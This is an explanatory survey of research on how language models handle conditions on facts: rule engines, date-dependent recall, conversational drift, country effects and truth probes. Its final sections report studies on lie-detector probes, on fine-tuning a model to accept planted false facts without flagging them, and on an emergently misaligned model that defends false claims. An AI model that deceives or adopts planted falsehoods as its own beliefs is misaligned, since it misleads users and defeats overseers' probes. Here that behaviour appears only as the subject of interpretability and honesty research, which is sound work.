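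The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite existing test items to include negations, "if" clauses and "unless" clauses. They compared the LOGicalThought system with four ways of prompting a model directly, using six models on four benchmarks. Averaged over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the system scored about 3 points higher than the best prompt, though the best prompt scored higher in four of them. On tax law, the small model Mistral 7B scored 72.4 per cent with the system and 65.1 per cent with the best prompt. On contracts, DeepSeek R1 scored 70.2 per cent with the system and 70.1 per cent with the best prompt. The largest gain on any benchmark was 13.2 points for "if" items and 5.5 for "unless" items. The smaller gain on "unless" items is surprising because the system was designed around exceptions.

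Written policies seem to be a more favourable case. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into answer set rules once. For each question, a weaker model extracted the facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a logic engine applied the rules. On airline baggage fees, three open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters got 94 to 100 per cent of the answers right this way, compared with at most 38 per cent when they answered directly from the policy text.

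That comparison overstates the engine's advantage. A much stronger model wrote the engine's rules, and the direct answers averaged about 60 tokens, which left little room for adding up fees step by step. On workplace conduct rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, accuracy was 93 to 97 per cent with or without the engine. Applying such a rule requires judging whether a situation breaks it, and the language model made that judgement in both setups.

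### Conditions that never reach the engine

An engine checks only the conditions in its rules, and translating a text into rules can lose or distort the text's conditions. Two sample programs in the appendix of *LOGicalThought* contain such errors. In the first, a tax clause covers "a stepfather or stepmother", but the program's rule for that clause describes the sibling of a parent. In the second, the Dungeons & Dragons rules forbid a player from willingly ending a move in a space that another creature occupies. The program omits this ban, and its only rule allows any creature with a speed above zero to end its move in an ally's space.

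Such losses may be common. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their translations may not cover a whole policy and that some have known gaps. On income tax, all four of their models scored 31 per cent with the engine, although the smallest had only 8 billion parameters. The models shared one set of rules, which probably limited their scores. Ishay and Lee counted 46 missing constraints in programs that models wrote without a guide to the language. A short guide reduced this to 32, but a long one raised it to 66. Having a model check its own program helps, but 5 per cent of the outputs that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37 per cent of those that DeepSeek V3 accepted.

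Small error rates add up over a long policy. If a policy has 40 conditions and the translator keeps each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that it keeps all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. A lost condition causes the same mistake in every case that depends on it.

Even a perfect translation would leave the indefinite clauses unresolved. An engine with exceptions for penguins, ostriches and broken wings would conclude that a gull coated in crude oil can fly. If the author adds a catch-all exception, something has to decide whether crude oil counts. A language model that has read about oil spills would probably decide correctly, but then the network is again handling the open-ended part of the clause.

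### Rules that people can correct

Defenders of explicit rules can reply that mistakes in the rules are visible. A tax lawyer can find the error by comparing the stepparent clause with its translation, and changing one line fixes it for every later case. Correcting the same mistake in a network takes more training or an edit, and then someone has to test which other answers have changed.

Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026) built *ABDA-NL* around this advantage. Users describe a rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal version. The system rejects malformed proposals and shows the rest both as a sentence and in formal notation. A rule takes effect only after the user confirms it. A deterministic engine then works out which conclusions to accept, without any influence from the model.

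Bowers and colleagues' main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. A second rule, that inconsistent testimony is unreliable, cancels the first without implying that he lacked control. Users can preview which conclusions would change if they suspended an assumption. They report no benchmark scores, so it is unclear how often users catch a bad translation. Missing rules are also harder to notice than wrong ones, and this dispute alone takes 38 rules and 20 assumptions.

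### Needed or only helpful

The claim that scope needs a mechanism outside the network is most convincing when someone requires a guarantee. Ordinary code can guarantee that a hospital's software checks a child's age, which a trained network currently can't do. But the guarantee covers only conditions that someone has written down correctly, and only patients whose age reaches the program correctly.

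The view is much weaker as a claim about accuracy. For it to hold, the gap between models with and without an engine would have to persist as models improve, and the evidence for that is mixed. In LOGicalThought, the average gain over the best prompt was about 6 points for the two smallest models and about 1 point for the other four. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models that Ishay and Lee tested, still rose from 61 to 94 per cent on the credulous task. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

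The weaker claim, that a separate mechanism helps, is well supported for tasks with many interacting rules and clear facts. Current models can get this help without a purpose-built hybrid, because they can write and run programs themselves, and ABDA-NL already lets coding agents operate its engine. However, a model that chooses when to call an engine may fail to call it when it hasn't noticed that a condition matters.

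## How models select a fact by the date it holds

A network has no separate field for the condition on a fact, but a condition in the prompt could still have its own causal role. Changing only the condition would then change some internal state that pushes the answer towards what is right under the new condition. Researchers have examined this most closely for dates. A year is a definite condition, and public records of who held an office or played for a club that year make it easy to check whether a model has picked the right fact. There is good evidence that models use a stated year in this way, much weaker evidence that they do so with a year they have to carry over from earlier in a conversation, and hardly any evidence for conditions other than time.

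### One sentence, two years

Most research on how models recall facts treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A triple is not enough for "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", because the right ending depends on the year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, therefore add an anchor, an expression in the prompt that fixes the condition. This turns the triple into a quadruple:

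(2010, Cristiano Ronaldo, played for, Real Madrid)
(2020, Cristiano Ronaldo, played for, Juventus)

Let f(a, s, r) be the correct object for anchor a, subject s and relation r. The anchor matters when f(a, s, r) ≠ f(a′, s, r) for some anchors a and a′. Niwa and colleagues call the task of finding f(a, s, r) "anchored factual recall".

They took their facts from TempLAMA, the collection of dated statements that Dhingra and colleagues had used to test models trained with dates. It pairs each subject and relation with years from 2010 to 2020. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each prompt gave five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years, then a query such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They paired each query with one that differed only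 in the year, and kept the pair only if the model answered both correctly.

### Two routes from the year to the answer

A transformer processes text from left to right, so each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the Ronaldo sentence, the name, "played" and "for" can all receive information from "2010", and the model predicts the club at "for". Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from one of these three positions at a time, across nine neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

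Blocking the path from the year to the subject's name disrupted the answer in the early and middle layers. Blocking the path from the year to "for", the final token, mattered only from the middle layers onward, and blocking the path to "played" mattered little. The order was the same in all four models. So the year reaches the answer by two routes, one through the subject's name and one directly to the final token.

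They used activation patching to test how the year changes the model's activations at the subject's name. In the Ronaldo example, this means copying the activations at the last token of his name from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. On average across the tested facts, the patch raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second year's. When a subject had other answers for other years, the scores of those answers hardly changed. A patch that only made the model less certain, or more likely to name any club, would not have had this effect.

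The size of such an effect is easiest to express as a share of the gap between the two runs. Let D be the score of Real Madrid minus the score of Juventus. The recovery is then

R = (D after the intervention − D in the 2020 run) / (D in the 2010 run − D in the 2020 run)

Suppose D is 4 in the 2010 run and −4 in the 2020 run. An intervention that raises D from −4 to −1 in the 2020 run has a recovery of 3/8, or about 0.38. The model would still answer Juventus, but with a smaller lead over Real Madrid.

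The patched state is closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to "Ronaldo" plus a "2010" component that is the same for every name. To test for such a shared component, Niwa and colleagues averaged the difference between two years' activations over other subjects and added it to the name's activations in the second run. They also blocked all other access to the year. The true activations from the first year recovered 0.24 to 0.38 of the gap, depending on the model, while the shared component recovered between −0.01 and 0.10. In each model, the shared component accounted for at most about a quarter of the effect.

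This could mean that the model has a general procedure that uses the year to look up each subject's career, or that it has something like a table of names and years. The control rules out only the simplest general procedure, in which the same vector works for every subject. A better test would be to train a model on invented players whose careers appear as spans, such as "from 2012 to 2016 she played for Ajax", and then ask about 2014. A table built from names and years that occur together would have no entry for 2014.

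The relation also matters on the route through the name. Replacing "played for" with another relation affected which attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) drew on the name much more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10 per cent of heads most sensitive to the relation and deleted what they took from the name. This changed 52 to 67 per cent of the right answers, compared with 8 to 12 per cent for similar heads chosen at random. So the year adjusts the information the model holds at the name, and the relation determines what the model takes from it.

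On the direct route, the multi-layer perceptrons at "for" turn the year's signal into a preference for a particular club, mainly in the upper layers. Niwa and colleagues added the signal from the first year's run to the second run at this position and recovered 0.37 to 0.49 of the gap. When they froze the multi-layer perceptrons there, they recovered at most 0.01.

The two routes work in parallel. When each was opened alone, their effects added up to within 5 per cent of their joint effect in three models and fell 7 per cent short in the fourth. Together they accounted for 69 to 90 per cent of the year's influence. The route through the name contributed 64 to 75 per cent of the two routes' combined effect for political offices and other positions, but only 20 to 46 per cent for sports teams. So in the Ronaldo sentence, most of the year's influence probably goes directly to "for". A researcher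 who blocked only the route through his name might wrongly conclude that the model made little use of the year.

### Successes only

These experiments pass the intervention test for a stated year, since changing an internal state changed the answer in the direction expected from the year. But they explain only how models answer correctly. When a model wrongly answers "Juventus" for 2010, the signal from the year may never have arrived, or it may have been too weak to change the answer. Repeating the interventions on wrong answers could distinguish these cases.

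The prompts were also very favourable, because the year always came first in the sentence and followed five examples in which a year in the same position determined the answer. If the year had come after the name, the name's tokens could not have received it, and the first route could not have existed. Niwa and colleagues tested only English and only one sentence pattern, because other word orders that keep the object last sound unnatural in English. Their models are small by the standards of late 2026.

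Two other studies looked for parts of a model that deal with time. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads that were important for recalling time-dependent facts but apparently not for timeless ones. Disabling one or two of these heads lowered the average probability of right answers about time-dependent facts from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent in Llama 2 and from 35.4 to 26.0 per cent in Phi-3-mini. Scores on timeless facts changed by less than one point. The heads also responded when the prompt described a year as the one in which Athens hosted the Summer Olympics, so they don't depend on seeing digits. But the models kept most of their ability to recall time-dependent facts without these heads, so a few heads probably don't account for all of it.

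Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, studied finer components than attention heads by splitting the computation of the multi-layer perceptrons into thousands of features. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that were active for every year from 2020 to 2024. Reversing these features cut the overlap with the right dated answer from above 0.9 (out of 1) to between 0.30 and 0.49. Reversing 31 random features lowered it less, to between 0.74 and 0.83.

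Steering the model toward a year proved much harder than removing one. Govindan and colleagues took questions about the present and amplified about 40 features specific to 2020. The score for 2020's answers rose from 0.07 to 0.18, about half of the 0.35 that the model reached when the question named the year. The gain for 2024 was negligible. One of the year-specific features also responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic, so part of the difficulty may be that the model doesn't represent years separately from the events in them. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing the general time features also seriously affected performance on arithmetic and common-sense questions, so those features were not purely about time.

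### How often models place a fact in the right period

To learn how dependable the selection is, one has to include the facts that models get wrong. TimeStress, a dataset from Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, contains 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period, with about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates for each. A model passes a comparison if it gives the answer a higher probability with a correct date than with an incorrect one:

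P(Obama | president of the USA, 2011) > P(Obama | president of the USA, 1998)

The five best of 18 models passed 72 to 83 per cent of these comparisons, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But passing is easier than answering correctly. A model that gives Obama a probability of 30 per cent for 2011 and 10 per cent for 1998 passes, even if it gives another name 50 per cent for 2011.

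A stricter measure counts only the facts on which a model passes every comparison. The best model on this measure, a version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, did so for 6 per cent of facts. A model can score this low and still pass nearly all individual comparisons. If every correct date is compared with every incorrect date of the same precision, there are roughly 270 comparisons per fact. A model that passed each with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, would pass all of them for only 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 7 per cent, of the facts.

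Models sometimes prefer dates far from the period in which a fact was true, even for facts they usually date correctly. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts on which a model passed at least 95 per cent of comparisons and measured how far the remaining errors lay from the middle of the true period, in multiples of its length. Nine per cent of these errors were at least three lengths away, which for Obama's eight years in office is like preferring 1988 to a year in which he was president. If models were unsure only about when the period began and ended, the errors would cluster near those dates.

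Models also failed to transfer what they knew between levels of precision. A fact that holds throughout 2011 must hold in May 2011. But when one of the five most robust models got a fact right every time at one level (years, months or days), it failed to do so at another level 38 per cent of the time. Telling the models that years consist of months and months of days helped only a little. This counts against the idea that models represent the start and end of a period and check whether a date falls between them.

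The probabilities look more like a record of what people write. They were highest for years when the fact was true and declined gradually outside that period. Years in which a fact began or ended also scored well above plainly wrong years. Ammar Khodja and colleagues attribute this to the many texts about people taking up and leaving posts. The view that models learn scope from text predicts this pattern, but it also implies that models can learn a loose association between a fact and a period, without firm limits.

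### When the year has to carry over

People seldom repeat a date in every sentence. Someone who asks who ran Apple in 1998 and then asks "What products did they oversee?" still means 1998. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether models keep to the earlier date. Its benchmark, ChronoScope, has about 1.47 million short conversations generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The first question gives a year, and later questions may rely on it, replace it or apply it to someone else. The models were instructed to keep to the established period unless a question changed it.

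Atri and colleagues define drift as giving today's answer when the right historical answer is different. They measured it with the follow-up question alone, with the model's own earlier answers, and with correct earlier answers supplied:

| Models | Question alone | Own earlier answers | Correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29–35% | 22–28% | 16–23% |
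| Six open models | 1–3% | 0–1% | 2–8% |

When a model sees only the question, today's answer is often a sensible guess, since nothing indicates another period. Adding the conversation reduced drift in the three closed models but left more than half of it in place, so the earlier year had some effect, though often not enough to prevent drift. The open models drifted less, but this is not a sign of skill, because a model can drift to today's answer only if it knows that answer. With correct earlier answers supplied, the open models got only 23 to 31 per cent of follow-ups right, so most of their errors were probably not drift.

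The routes that Niwa and colleagues found suggest why a model might use a stated year at first and then stop using it. Both routes depend on later tokens attending to the year. In the Ronaldo sentence, the year is right beside his name. In a conversation, the tokens of a new question have to attend to a year several sentences back, perhaps with other years in between. If little information about the year reaches them, the model is likely to give the fact that is most common in its training text. Nobody seems to have run these interventions on conversations, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, patching in the name's activations from a prompt that states the year should correct many of the drifted answers.

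A model's default year may also be hard to change. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* used verb tense to infer what year a model treats as the present, and also tested models that were told it was a different year. One small model, fine-tuned on prompts that state the current year, correctly reported the year in its instructions for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched that year for only 1.7 per cent. For example, when told it was 2041, it gave 2041 as the current year but used tenses that implied 2024. The two behaviours relied on different internal mechanisms. The tense test does not measure factual recall, and the best tense result for any model tested was much higher, at 53 per cent. Still, a model that can report the year it was given may still use its default year in other tasks.

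ChronoScope gives less direct support to this explanation than its headline results suggest. When Qwen-2.5-7B was given the correct earlier answers, its accuracy was 41 per cent on follow-ups that carried over the earlier year and 2.7 per cent on those that stated a new one. Drift was also higher with a new year, at 18.7 per cent compared with 7.8. If carrying a year forward were the main difficulty, accuracy should have been lower and drift higher when the year carried over. The model may have been following the earlier year too closely, or the questions may have differed in difficulty. Some of the carried-over questions ask which country a district is in, while one that switches years asks where an academic worked in 2005.

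Some of the benchmark's expected answers are also doubtful. In one published example, the expected answer for a politician's party in 2022 is the Nazi Party, which ceased to exist in 1945. ChronoScope treats a fact with no recorded end date as still true, which probably explains the mistake. A cleaner experiment would vary only whether the last question in a conversation repeats the year. It should also let models write more than the bare answer, which ChronoScope's instructions forbade, because a model could then restate the year itself when the question leaves it out.

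### Places, laws and patients

Country is the condition researchers have studied most after time, though mainly by looking at models' answers. Mukherjee and colleagues counted how often a model switched between two countries' right answers, but they did not trace the country's influence through the model's layers.

The closest counterpart to the work on dates is *The Culture Within* (2026), in which Arif, Danisman and colleagues wrote 9,261 everyday situations covering 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped gift (set it aside to open later). Naming the country raised the share of open-ended answers that fitted local custom by 15 to 23 percentage points. Naming the United States changed the models' activations least, so their activations with no country named were already close to those for an American setting. The more a country's name changed the activations,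 the more it tended to improve the answers. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't copy one country's activations into a prompt about another.

Their causal experiments concerned claims about customs. When a prompt named Indonesia and falsely added that people there open gifts at once, most answers followed the false claim. Cutting off attention to the claim returned Llama and Gemma to almost the same level as when the prompt gave only the country, so the claim had overridden the models' knowledge of the country without erasing it. Niwa and colleagues' prompts contained no false statements about the facts in question, so their results don't show whether models given a year would resist a false claim any better.

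A model can also respond to a place without tracking where its claims hold. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) changed only the patient's country in requests to screen for chronic kidney disease. Some predictions changed, mainly in borderline cases, but countries where the disease is about equally common did not consistently get similar results. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given a user's location sometimes used it in answers where it was irrelevant. In both studies the country affected the output, but the effect did not match the circumstances in which country matters.

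### What would extend the result beyond dates

A direct extension of Niwa and colleagues' experiment would replace the year with a country and keep the rest of the design. The model should complete "In Japan, the school year starts in" with April, and the same sentence about Australia with January or February. If copying activations from the Japanese prompt into the Australian one made April more likely, made the Australian answer less likely and did not change the probabilities of other countries' answers, the country would have the same kind of role as the year. The experiment would also need questions whose answers don't depend on the country, such as the chemical formula of water, where the same patch should have no effect.

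Laws would supply plenty of material. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual knowledge, has a category for questions whose answers depend on the jurisdiction, such as those about tax thresholds, speed limits and prescription rules. Groups of patients are harder to use, because the right answer for a group is often a matter of degree and the evidence may be disputed.

Even success with countries and laws would not show whether a model can use a condition like air pressure. The model has learned both of Ronaldo's clubs, and the year selects one. Few texts give the boiling point of water at 83 kPa, so a model would usually have to calculate it. To test this, a researcher could copy activations from prompts with a range of pressures into a prompt that says 101.3 kPa. If the predicted boiling point fell smoothly as the copied pressure fell, including at pressures absent from the training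 text, the model would be using the condition to calculate answers as well as to choose between stored ones.

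## Whether internal signals of truth change with context

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novel but false as history, and "the Sun goes round the Earth" is true only according to astronomers like Ptolemy. A story, speaker or document limits a claim much as a year does, but changing it doesn't change the facts. Cristiano Ronaldo really did play for different clubs in 2012 and 2019, while asking a model to speak as Ptolemy changes nothing about the Sun. Researchers have found patterns of activation that distinguish true statements from false ones, but they disagree about whether these patterns represent truth itself or truth relative to a story, speaker or document.

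### How to find a truth direction

The usual method is to run a model on many statements labelled true or false and compare the activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for Llama 2 models with simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Let μ⁺ be the average activation for the true statements and μ⁻ the average for the false ones. The truth direction is the difference between these means:

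θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A probe then gives a new statement, with activation x, a probability of being true:

p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is a statement's activation minus the average over all the statements. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). A statement at (2.8, 5) is (0.8, 4) from the midpoint, (2, 1), so θ · x is 1.6 and p is 0.83. The second number doesn't affect p because its average is the same for true and false statements.

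The direction also did well on the intervention test. Marks and Tegmark took a direction learned from statements about cities and added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the output 85 per cent of the way from its usual level for false statements to that for true ones. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements moved the output 97 per cent of the way back.

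True statements are usually also likely text, so a probe trained to detect truth might detect likelihood instead. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements in which the true ones were unlikely text, as is often the case with negations. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The truth direction therefore doesn't only measure how likely the text is. But all the statements were uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

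Other probes also had difficulty with negation. According to *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026), Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the problem in 2024 to truth occupying a two-dimensional plane in the activations, where earlier work had looked for a single direction. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn a direction in that plane that fails for negated ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that performance on negations also depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so weaker models may have no consistent truth direction.

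### When the context supplies the facts

Some statements have no truth value until the context provides one. "The children are wet" could be true or false on its own, but it is true of a picture that shows four children playing in water. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested truth probes on similar pairs of premises and statements and on school science questions, and found that the probes respond to premises. In Llama-2-7B, one probe trained without premises gave answers to the science questions an average probability of 0.50. This rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

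The same probe's output also changed with text that should have made no difference. Random characters in place of a premise changed the probability about as much, on average, as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 90 per cent as much. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probe on text that included premises, the changes caused by irrelevant text fell to a little over half the size of those caused by relevant premises. A change in a truth signal is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred what the context implies, unless the researcher compares it with the change that irrelevant text causes.

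Adarsh and colleagues made that comparison while measuring how context changes the truth direction itself. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight datasets, including fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. For each statement they computed a vector v, the activation for a true completion minus the activation for a false one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt (v_c) and once without (v_n). The angle φ between the two shows how far context turns the vector:

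cos φ = (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)

They also compared the vectors' lengths, to see whether context pushes the true and false completions further apart.

In early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle between them fell sharply in the middle layers but never reached zero, and in later layers it levelled off or rose again. In the two larger models, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. The fall came later in the two smaller models. Context also generally lengthened the vectors, most of all in the middle layers, though by the final layer the results were mixed for three of the four models.

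Passages that contradicted a model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it did. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text did, while agreeing passages turned it between 2 degrees more and 10 degrees less than the irrelevant text. In three of the models, the angle for contradicting passages kept growing in the later layers. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the document and the stored fact are still competing in those layers.

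It is less clear that these results concern truth. The vectors come from prompting the model to support or refute a statement. v is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one. If every label in the datasets were wrong, v_c and v_n would both reverse, but their lengths and the angle between them would stay the same, and so would the results. The results describe how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, and that difference may mostly reflect stance.

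*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives more direct evidence about false documents. The study put a false fact in a marked field of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. It then used a "Jacobian lens", which translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it makes more likely in the output, to measure how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. In the ordinary model, these words came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. When the model accepted the false fact in its answer, it almost always named the prompt as the source. So this model distinguished "true" from "true given this document", both internally and in its answers.

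Training can remove the internal separation between true facts and false facts given in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on news articles, textbook passages and other synthetic documents, each written as if the false fact in the preceding prompt were true. When tested on false facts it had never seen, the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in 9 per cent of simple questions before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. The internal signs of falsity for these facts fell to the level for true facts. They fell less for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so the model had learned to treat the marked field containing the false fact differently.

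### When the model plays a part

A persona is a harder case than a document because the model has to produce the false claims as its own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gave models 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each persona, it compared two kinds of false statement. The first kind was widely believed in the persona's time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, while the second covered similar topics but people of the time would already have rejected it. If a model took on Darwin's view of the world, only the first kind should start to look true.

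On the probe's scale, 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 300 answers written in character moved the era's false beliefs only 0.05 toward "true". A deeper method, Open Character Training, moved them 0.124. It trains a model on answers that follow a written description of the character's worldview, then on the character's reflections about itself.

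One passage of the paper gives the second figure, 0.124, as the movement itself, and another gives it as the difference between the believed and the rejected statements at layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance on chat-formatted statements at that layer. At layer 56, where the probe works well, the difference was 0.201.

They also tested behaviour in two ways. In the first, the model's previous message asserted a false claim, and the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. For comparison, the table includes a model with emergent misalignment, meaning it behaves badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. That model was tested on different claims, and its probe figure is for statements that deny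 or excuse historical atrocities.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model with persona fine-tuning defended 65 per cent of the true statements that people of the persona's time had also believed, so it wasn't simply giving in to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. The probe moved by 0.28 in the last row, so its small movement under persona fine-tuning doesn't just mean that it can't move. Within personas, the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak, at 0.21.

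Other role-play has reversed the signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction to yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. To guard against finding a direction that only tracked the answer the prompt called for, they included prompts announcing that it was "opposite day" and kept the original labels. Then they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The direction still separated right answers from wrong ones on basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's own topic, so that false answers looked factual. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 per cent to zero.

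In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. The signal changed much less when the model wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request, and a story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect. The model seems to keep a story's claims separate from facts when the story is openly labelled as fiction, at least when the question that follows is not part of the story.

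The two sets of results may differ because Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "yes" or "no". This can't be the whole explanation, since Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's message. The probes were also trained differently. A probe trained on "yes" and "no" has more opportunity to learn which answer suits the conversation, even if its training includes some examples from opposite day.

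### Which probes transfer

If a model had one signal for truth, a probe trained on one kind of truth should work on the others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, truths within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behaviour. One of the facts about the world, "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", includes the condition under which it holds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

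A probe that transfers between fact and fiction, scoring statements about Frodo's journey and the boiling point of water as equally true, does not separate "true" from "true in the story". It could be detecting whether a statement is correct in its usual context, which for Frodo is fiction, or whether the statement sounds familiar.

The probes failed when the truth differed from what the user expected. In one test, a user with an impressive biography suggested an answer, and the model changed its own answer to agree. In another, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements rather than true ones. Ying and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen honest item above a randomly chosen dishonest one, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these tests.

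In the second test, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation. A probe for literal truth should then score near 0 and a probe for meeting expectations near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones, as it would if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

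A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that work in every domain and others that work only in particular domains. But the general direction can't be literal truth, because with the reversed labels it places ordinary true statements on the same side as false statements by someone who is supposed to be lying. "Appropriate in this context" describes it better. The general direction also did poorly in a causal test on Llama-3.1-8B, where shifting activations along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions. Shifting them along most of the narrow directions slightly increased that preference.

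Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for properties that probes confuse with truth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, every false answer came with a persona's system prompt and every true answer with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The training data of several earlier probes had the same flaw. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, and many of the eight published probes they tested could no longer identify the false ones.

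Three further tests set truth against a property that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt follow a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable.
- Persona belief: the prompt states that a character, Nora, privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round ones.

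Every published probe failed at least one of these three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three and was the best at separating facts from falsehoods when the model played a persona. So these models carry information about ordinary facts even while they play someone who denies them, and the earlier probes had mixed that information with other things.

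### The frame or plausible text

A truth signal could stay the same while a model plays Darwin for two reasons. The model may represent what Darwin would say separately from what is true. Or the probe may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds in general, which a persona would not be expected to change.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that these signals track plausibility. After persona fine-tuning, the false beliefs of the persona's time scored 0.43 on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale. Fine-tuning had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they apparently began at about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements. Old textbooks often discuss the aether, so a probe may give sentences about it intermediate scores. However, statements that people of the time rejected had similar scores, so the probe may just give less extreme scores to any statement more complicated than the location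 of a city. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a direction learned only from likely and unlikely text also moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts on Spanish words more than half of the way.

Sturgeon and colleagues reply that the direction separating believed from rejected statements is almost at right angles to their truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two probes can be at right angles by ordinary cosine and still overlap in practice. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained only 56 per cent of the variation in how well one did on the other's data, while a version that gives more weight to the directions in which activations actually vary explained 98 per cent.

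The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues is better evidence that models separate the frame from the facts, because it passed the tests for likelihood and persona belief. But their likelihood test changes how probable an answer is in one prompt. The probe could still be tracking general plausibility, since the true answers were basic facts that many texts repeat. To rule that out, researchers need claims that become true or false depending on a condition, with no change in wording.

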